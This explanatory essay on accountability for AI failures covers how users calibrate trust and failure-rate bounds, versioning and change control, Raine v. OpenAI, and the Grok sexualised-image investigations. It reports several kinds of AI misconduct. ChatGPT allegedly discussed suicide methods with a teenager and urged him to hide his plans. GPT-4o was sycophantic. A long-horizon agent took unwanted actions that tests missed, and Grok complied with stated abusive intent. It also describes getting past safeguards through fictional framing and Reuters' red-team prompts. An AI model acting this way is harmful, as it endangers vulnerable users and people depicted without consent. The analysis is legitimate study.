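The harder problem is that the rule detects only what somebody measures. If the stroke software's developer recorded one accuracy figure for all ages, the distance would be tiny and the doctors would get no warning. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the results of its existing tests generally looked good, so the update might never have crossed a threshold set on those tests.

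### What a clean record is worth

A cautious user might check a new chatbot's answers at first and relax as it proves reliable. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of 600 uses without a failure is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. So after 600 uses without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.5%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

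A user who puts 100 questions a week to a model that changes every six weeks gets 600 uses of each version. If she restarts her count with each version, she can never show a failure rate below about 0.5%. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, or one about every ten weeks. At that pace she would get 1,000 uses of each version, and the lowest failure rate she could show would be about 0.3%.

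Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. For the hospital pharmacist, relying on the chatbot is better than checking it if its error rate is below 1.2%. To show that it is, she needs 250 answers without an error, which takes two and a half weeks. If a wrong dose does ten times as much harm, the rate has to be below 0.12%, and she needs 2,500 answers without an error. That takes 25 weeks, and four new versions of the chatbot will have arrived before she finishes.

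These figures are a best case because they assume the pharmacist finds no mistakes. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% is good enough for her lower-stakes questions, but it has only about an 8% chance of answering 250 of them without a mistake. One mistake in *n* uses raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so she would have to keep checking longer.

The developer is in a much better position to test the model. When it withdrew the update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it checked a million answers from a single version and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.0003%. The pharmacist would need 192 years to ask that many questions. This is a strong reason to expect developers to do most of the testing and to publish the results in enough detail for others to use.

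The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate stays the same, and that future questions will resemble past ones. Pooling makes the last assumption less likely to hold. A million correct answers about adults' doses are weak evidence about children's doses, so a user with unusual questions may learn more from her own 600 answers than from everyone else's million. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each failure. OpenAI had many users in April 2025, but a thumbs-up from a flattered user would have counted as a success.

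In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people's trust becomes better calibrated as they use a system. In a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and plan filed in advance, they showed 418 people in the UK the output of software that assesses skin lesions for cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the lesion, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

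The researchers gave each participant one of five introductions and one of five sets of cases. The fullest introduction warned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. The software performed better on some sets of cases than on others. The researchers defined calibration as how closely a participant's ratings matched the software's performance.

The researchers had expected calibration to improve with experience but found no evidence that it did. Compared with the barest introduction, the warning about limitations affected some of the case-by-case ratings, but it had no reliable effect on general trust in the system after allowing for differences between participants. The set of cases people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, while the introductions added only about 3%.

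"No evidence" is the right phrase because the researchers could not reliably fit the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case. The trial was also short, at fifteen cases. A participant might guess from a lesion's shape and colour that the software was wrong, but she never found out whether she was right, because only the researchers had the true diagnoses. The pharmacist who looks up each dose does find out, so she ought to learn more from experience. The software also stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how people adjust when a system changes.

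Discarding the whole record when a system changes is probably too strict, since many updates leave most answers unchanged. Suppose the pharmacist halves the weight of each old use after every update. Over many versions, her effective record approaches 1,200 uses, for a bound of 0.25%. If she instead keeps 90% of the weight each time, it approaches 6,000 uses, for a bound of 0.05%. She cannot know which fraction is right. On one of Chen and colleagues' other arithmetic tasks, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June 2023, so keeping 90% would have been far too generous.

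A better method is to keep the questions and the checked answers, which can be used to test any version. If the pharmacist has 2,500 doses she has already looked up, she can ask each new version the same questions on the day it arrives. If it gets them all right, she has her 0.12% bound for that version. A hospital could do this more easily than a single pharmacist, but it would need some warning that a new version was coming.

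### Managing change

A developer can provide that warning by keeping fixed versions available and giving notice before it retires them. An operator can then stay on a version it has tested while it tries the next one. OpenAI offered such versions to software developers in 2023, though according to Narayanan and Kapoor it maintained each for only a few months. ChatGPT's ordinary users had less control. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one of them asked for a simple change log and the chance to defer or decline an update.

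A year on one version would give the pharmacist 5,200 uses and a bound of about 0.06%. But a fixed version keeps its faults, and a user allowed to stay on the sycophantic GPT-4o might have declined the repair. Conditions can also change while the model stays fixed, as the scanners did in the stroke example. Notice of a change is useful mainly to people who can test the model, such as a hospital with an answer key. Someone who uses ChatGPT for advice about her marriage can't do much with a version number.

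The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer agree on changes with it in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

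*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made in this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The manufacturer also had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and to show that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. A comparison of this last kind would expose the change in the stroke software.

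*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had such a plan. The great advantage of these plans is that the manufacturer has to accept a pass mark, reviewed by someone outside the company, before it sees the new version's results. OpenAI made its decision about the GPT-4o update after seeing the results, which included favourable trial data. But a pass mark is much easier to set for diagnosing one disease than for a chatbot that people use for many purposes. A plan for GPT-4o would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to include a test for sycophancy.

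Staged access is better suited to problems nobody has anticipated. The developer gives a model to a few people, watches what happens, and widens access only if it goes well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work by itself for long periods, which the company had released to a limited group of its staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited internal access.

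OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Without the number of sessions, readers can't use this to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The recreated situations were also a fairly easy test, since similar incidents had prompted the safeguards. Still, the pause came when only some of OpenAI's own staff had access to the model. The GPT-4o update also had a small trial, but OpenAI was checking whether people liked it, and then released it to everyone over two days.

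## Misuse or defective product: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for about seven months, at first for help with geometry and chemistry and later as a confidant. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, and OpenAI claims that Adam misused it. No court has decided between these claims, so the accounts of the conversations are still allegations. The chat logs OpenAI gave the court are under seal.

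### The two accounts

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the parents' case. By late 2024 Adam was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and from January 2025 it answered his questions about methods. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep them hidden. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a note to his parents. The parents blame features OpenAI chose, including memory of past conversations, human-sounding empathy, flattery, and a tendency to keep the conversation going.

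They also say that OpenAI could see the danger. Its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to the summary of the complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* by Orlins, a public defender who sides with the parents. Yet the system never ended a conversation with Adam, although it refused when he asked for a picture of a famous person.

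In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm, or to rely on output as their only source of factual information. According to Orlins, OpenAI also says that Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent, that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got round its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story.

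OpenAI also attributes Adam's death to causes other than ChatGPT. Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had worsened his depression.

The parties disagree more about how to interpret the events than about the events themselves. Edelson PC itself quotes Adam's remark about being 11, and OpenAI has publicly objected that the quoted chats are selective and need context.

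### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026 a judge put *Raine* and eleven other lawsuits under joint management (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The order froze all twelve cases, including any dispute about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a new judge took over.

The new proceeding has grown since then. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers said at a hearing on 24 July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. The families were still fighting their cases on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). By then there was no known ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective,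 and no known trial date for *Raine*.

### Was the design defective?

The parents' first two claims rest on strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability covers products but generally not services or ideas, so the law firm Tyson & Mendes treats *Raine* as a test of whether a chatbot counts as a consumer product. If it doesn't, the parents still have their negligence claims but will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

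California courts use two tests for a design defect, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives. Under this second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

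*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains that the parents base their argument on what an ordinary consumer would expect. The argument looks promising on the facts they allege, since hardly anyone expects a homework helper to offer a teenager help with a suicide note. OpenAI could reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about such a new technology, and that a jury should instead weigh its risks and benefits with the help of experts.

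The weighing depends on what else OpenAI could have done. The parents want it to restore an old rule that, as they read it, made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide at all. That would have prevented the worst answers in Adam's case, but it might also turn away people who have told nobody else. Altman has estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably talked about it with ChatGPT, so either policy could have large effects. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a less drastic rule. Whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, and would tell them to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text the 988 crisis line. This would hardly affect other users, so it is a better alternative for the parents to put to a jury.

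After the parents sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and, according to Thubron, stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. In strict liability claims, California lets juries hear about later improvements to a product, so these changes could count as evidence that a safer design was possible. Edelson PC dismisses the parental controls as cosmetic because parents have to find them and switch them on.

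According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated check gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the night he died, a 0% score for self-harm risk. This complicates the claim that the danger was visible, although someone who had read the preceding weeks of messages would have understood the photograph immediately. The parents therefore also need their allegation that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and chose not to act on what they contained.

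### Would a warning have helped?

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew about or could have discovered, and that users would not recognise. The plaintiff has to show that the missing warning contributed substantially to the harm.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this over time, but didn't say when. Edelson PC, the parents' law firm, argues that OpenAI should have known from the start, citing a document OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. In the tests reported there, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, passed 100% of the time when asked single questions about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely on single questions,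 though it was built for long conversations. If so, the mistake resembles the one OpenAI made with the sycophantic update of April 2025, when no release test measured sycophancy.

Adam and his parents could not have learned of this weakness from the terms that OpenAI cites. The warning against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of truth is about false statements, and the crisis referrals included information on where Adam could find help but no warning that the product might become less safe the longer he talked to it. The referrals are better evidence that OpenAI took some care. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so if it made little more than 100 referrals, it made about one for every 13 mentions.

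It is less clear whether a better warning would have changed anything. A notice about long conversations would probably have meant little to Adam by March 2025, when he was spending almost four hours a day with ChatGPT. A warning to his parents might have helped, but OpenAI would have needed to know that he was a minor and how to reach them.

### Misuse by conversation

Adam misused ChatGPT in the sense that OpenAI's terms forbade some of what he did. This doesn't settle the case, because makers have to design for misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

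"Unforeseeable" is therefore the least convincing word in OpenAI's answer. OpenAI could hardly have forbidden a use it never foresaw, and it had also written instructions for how its models should respond to suicidal users. Its February 2025 rules cited providing self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model might do by simply obeying a user.

Those rules also make it hard to say where the misuse began. Asking about methods was misuse, but confiding in ChatGPT plainly was not, since OpenAI wanted the model to help such users "feel heard". Adam did both in the same chat box, and his parents say he got sympathetic answers to both. They also allege that ChatGPT offered help that the terms would have forbidden him to request. If a user accepts help that the product offers unprompted, that should not count against him as misuse. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that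 OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The invented story is a better argument for OpenAI. People who lie to get past a safeguard normally bear some responsibility for what follows, and no safeguard can catch every lie. But according to the complaint, Adam stated his purpose openly on the last night, and ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking and kept answering. If so, the story cannot explain those answers.

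### Dividing the fault

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what OpenAI has to pay. Under comparative fault, which California extended to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. If the jury put the loss at $10 million and Adam's share at 20%, OpenAI would pay at most $8 million. OpenAI might pay less if the jury also assigned a share to someone else, which is one reason for it to bring up the people who ignored Adam's cries for help.

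California judges a minor's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. A jury would therefore have to decide what to expect of a careful 16-year-old, and a breach of the terms would be only one factor. The terms are also weak as a contract, because minors in California can cancel most contracts. OpenAI sold Adam a paid subscription, and his parents say the company had no meaningful way of checking his age. An unenforced rule about parental consent does little to protect a child, though it may help the company defend itself later.

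A suicidal crisis makes it even harder to blame the user, because it impairs both foresight and self-control. The terms of use depend on users remembering a prohibition and weighing it calmly, and the suicidal people this one concerns are the least likely to do that. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Adam would be close to one if the terms made him responsible for the failure of safeguards he did not control.

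OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, which doesn't require showing that he was to blame. American courts have often treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. The parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, and Adam's suicidal thoughts at 11 do not rule out that ChatGPT made matters much worse at 16. Still, nobody can observe how those seven months would have gone without it. Causation seems to be the hardest part of the parents' case, and a jury will need the full logs to judge it.

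### Which version was defective?

A court can ask whether a car was defective when it left the factory. But OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release, along with the rules for its behaviour, which it has published since May 2024 in a document called the Model Spec.

The parents say OpenAI relaxed these rules twice. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to give distressed users space to talk, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care. Edelson PC says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

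This history supports the parents' case less clearly than they suggest. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously cover a boy who says he feels hopeless. The first change came four months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. By the parents' own account, he was getting answers about methods in January 2025, before the second change, so his growing use may reflect his worsening state as well as the new rules. Both versions of the Model Spec also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the parents allege, the instruction to stay in the conversation may have kept Adam talking, but the worst answers broke OpenAI's own rules.

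The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, which it released two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have flattered users too, but the admission isn't evidence about any version he used.

The lawyers who asked for joint management of the first cases argued that they all involved the same product "and even version". That argument will be harder to maintain as new cases join. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, are suing over conversations he had between January and April 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had retired GPT-4o by March, before those conversations ended. Yet Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join a proceeding that it describes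 as being about GPT-4o's design and deployment.

Even two people using the same version may get different behaviour, because the memory feature adapts answers to what each has said before. An expert would need to know the model, its instructions and the stored history at that moment to say what was wrong with a given answer. OpenAI is far more likely than the parents to have those records. It is still clear whom to sue despite the changes, because OpenAI trained every version and ran the service.

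### Settlements and state lawsuits

The closest earlier cases concern Character.AI, a service where people role-play with chatbots modelled on fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died by suicide after long involvement with its chatbots. Character.AI and its partner Google settled both families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI*.

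Misuse would have been an awkward defence there, because a child who becomes attached to a character is using the service much as its makers intended. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is a general tool, but people form attachments to general tools too. The Nation cites a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners that found only 6.5% had deliberately sought one. Forum members are not typical users, but the finding makes it harder to call the attachment unforeseeable.

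The settlements show that both sides preferred the agreed terms to a trial. They don't establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused either death, and they set no precedent for *Raine*. They also aren't evidence that the claims were weak, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a public trial would damage it even if it won. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't use the amount to judge the strength of the claims. An earlier ruling in the Setzer case is more useful to the Raines. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product claims go forward so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That was an early decision by a single trial judge, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

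In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed as a child by the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. The verdict may be overturned on appeal, and it doesn't bind jurors in chatbot cases, but it shows that a jury can treat psychological harm from a product's design as an injury.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception for claiming, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and of using children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so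 nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

These lawsuits largely avoid the questions that make *Raine* difficult. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, and the company can't defend itself by showing that a user broke its terms. The states will have to compare what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety with what it knew at the time, so it will matter when the company learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

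## Illegal images made on request: the Grok investigations

In the last days of 2025, people on the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. They typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" beneath someone else's picture, and Grok's account publicly posted the altered version. Some of the pictures showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X, so one business was both developer and operator. SpaceX, another of his companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

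Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI disagree about whether he misused ChatGPT. In the Grok cases, many users almost certainly meant to humiliate someone, and the people in the photographs took no part in the conversations with Grok. The dispute is over what xAI is responsible for when its users are plainly guilty.

### Counting the images

xAI switched on one-click image editing on 29 December, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Two days later Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report. These New York Times journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to pick out women and the other to pick out sexual content,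 and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, produced a higher estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million sexualised images in total. The two estimates are compatible, since CCDH also counted images of men and children and covered two more days.

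CCDH extrapolated its best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, from 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or establish who had consented. The estimate of three million sexualised images is therefore not a count of crimes, since it would include a picture of a woman who had asked Grok to put her in a bikini. But even if nine-tenths of the child images were errors, 2,300 would remain from eleven days.

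AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of over 20,000 images, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%. The second figure is four times CCDH's, but it isn't limited to sexualised images. CIR's *Grok’d*, which covers 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single day, is better evidence of what users wanted. Women were the targets of 72% of the requests, and 98% of those targeting women were sexual. The sample contained only abusive requests, so it can't show how common they were.

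### Three responses in two weeks

On 3 January the X account DogeDesigner posted that blaming Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (BestMediaInfo reproduces both posts). X's safety team soon repeated the warning.

It is reasonable to threaten people who commit crimes, but requesting an illegal picture from Grok differs from uploading one because xAI's computers make the picture. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas these users started with only an ordinary photograph and a few words. The threat also works only on people who expect to be identified.

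X addressed that weakness on 8 and 9 January, when it limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. X said this would let it hold abusers accountable (PTI's *X implements tech measures to prevent Grok from generating sexualised AI content* (2026)). The number of images fell sharply. But by taking this step, X conceded that it had been giving the tool to people it could not easily trace, and that it could stop whenever it liked. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", and said the change proved X could act quickly when it wanted to (The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026)). Payment details help the police only after the woman in the photograph has been harmed.

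The third response, on 14 January, came sixteen days after the editing feature launched and conceded the most. X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). So xAI could recognise and refuse such edit requests from any user, and could tell roughly where users were.

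A later fix doesn't always show that a company could have prevented the problem, because engineers sometimes learn what to block only by seeing the abuse. Musk made a similar point on the day of the new restrictions, writing that Grok refuses illegal requests and that where "adversarial hacking" gets round this, "we fix the bug immediately". That may describe some cases, but not plain requests such as "put her in a bikini".

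The fix was also incomplete. Grok's account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues, and the separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

### Telling Grok that nobody had consented

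Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test that removed an excuse companies often give, that they can't know what a user intends. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories for Grok in which the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed.

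In the first round, on 14 to 16 January, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to the full report, reposted as LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 had said that the pictures were meant to degrade them. One reporter told Grok that a shy colleague had suffered abuse as a child, and then that he was crying over the pictures, but Grok kept making more. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, it produced images for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds, and with samples this small, chance alone could explain the drop from 82% to 67%.

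The reporters chose the prompts, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. They also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so many of the images might have been legal in some places. But recognizing the user's purpose didn't require guessing at anyone's character or history, because it was in the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical prompt. Those refusals show that the industry could build systems that refuse someone who states his bad intentions, but not that the rival systems would withstand a determined abuser.

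### What the regulators are investigating

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing its service. The platform must also take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing the most serious kinds, including child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. It must swiftly remove any illegal content it knows about. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

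X could breach these duties even if the police caught every person who asked for an illegal image. It could also meet them even if some images got through, provided that its assessment and precautions were good enough. Ofcom doesn't have to decide whose images they were, whereas the Munich judges had to decide whose statement Google's summary was. The Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a platform as that user's content, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains, but it still requires the platform to manage the risk.

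On 14 October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before the final one. Ofcom had also found that accounts without age checks could reach some pornography on X. X fixed this, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and to how X handles complaints and reports. No provisional decision was known by early December.

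The investigation doesn't cover images made in the separate Grok app or website because of gaps in how the Act applies to chatbots. Ofcom says xAI also restricted that service in January, after Ofcom approached the company. Reuters' results from the end of the month suggest those restrictions were incomplete or didn't apply everywhere.

The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. Platforms must also send the Commission a special assessment before they introduce a feature that could greatly change those risks. The Commission asked whether X had met either requirement for Grok (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). A senior official said there were grounds to believe that X had not made the special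 assessment and that the January restrictions had not resolved every risk (DW).

None of X's three regular risk reports so far has assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues from the companies' legal structure that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so the reports should cover it even though X might call it a separate service. Her view seems right because Grok posts on X from its own account, but the Commission had not ruled on the question when she wrote on 3 December. Leaving Grok out matters because outsiders may not learn that a company never considered a risk, whereas they can challenge one it rated too low.

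An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle thinks Europe needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needed a new one.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on 23 November under consumer protection law. The states allege that the companies left out standard safeguards to attract users and misled the public about the January restrictions (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims. X replied that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had then "acted promptly" to tighten them (quoted in Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026)).

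### Is Grok like a pen?

DogeDesigner's argument is correct in most cases. If someone writes a threatening letter, nobody blames the company that made the pen. The company didn't know about the letter and could not have stopped it without making pens useless. It didn't choose the words or deliver them. Companies would stop making general tools if they had to answer for every crime committed with them.

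xAI could hardly claim ignorance. It had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and it offered a "spicy mode" for images. An editing tool that accepts anyone's photograph will obviously attract people who want to undress someone. But foreseeability can't settle the matter by itself. Knife makers know that some buyers will stab people, and product law, which does expect makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, doesn't make them pay for every stabbing.

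xAI couldn't use the knife maker's better excuse, that nobody can make a knife that cuts only vegetables. Rival chatbots refused these requests, and X itself blocked many of them within about two weeks. But a chatbot can't verify consent, so a ban on putting real people in bikinis also stops a woman who wants to edit her own holiday photo. That inconvenience is minor compared with the harm, and these requests have no legitimate use when the picture shows a child.

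Unlike a pen, which adds nothing to a letter, Grok turned a few words into a realistic body. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists the points at which a company shapes such an image. The company selects the training data, writes the system prompt (instructions that accompany every request), may rewrite the user's request before the model receives it, and can check the finished picture before releasing it. Grok's published system prompt included an instruction that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Grok also marked some images as unsuitable for work, and X published them behind a warning although it could have blocked them.

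Salvaggio doesn't show that xAI used all of these controls, and the line about "girl" can be read innocently, since people often use the word for adult women. His point about publication is harder to answer, because photo-editing software leaves the result on the user's computer, while Grok posted its images publicly.

The strongest reason to reject the comparison, though, is that xAI keeps control of Grok while people use it, whereas a pen maker loses control of a pen once it's sold. xAI runs Grok as a service, and every request passes through its computers. The comparison would suit a model that people download and run themselves, because its developer can't see or stop what they do with it, although the developer would still have chosen the training data.

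### Why both can be fully responsible

Blaming the user doesn't reduce the company's share of the blame, though people often treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided between them. Suppose a man asks a locksmith to let him into a flat, and mentions that it belongs to his former wife and that she doesn't want him there. If the locksmith opens the door, his help doesn't make the man any less of an intruder, and the locksmith can't excuse himself by saying it was the man's idea. Each of them knew what would happen and could have refused.

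A model can't be blamed the way a locksmith can, and nobody at xAI read most of the requests. The people who ran Grok were more like the owner of a locksmith's firm who tells the staff to open any door without asking questions. According to Virginia's lawsuit, they instructed Grok in its system prompt to "assume good intent".

The users and the company also made different decisions. Each user decided to request an image and is responsible for that image, but only xAI could decide how Grok would treat such requests from everyone. James Broomhall, a lawyer interviewed by Reuters, said that under British law, users who create such images can be prosecuted and a company that fails to police its tools can face large fines.

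Compensation works differently. A victim can recover her loss only once, so a court may divide the damages by percentage, as a jury might in *Raine*, without implying that a company that pays 30% of them committed 30% of a wrong.

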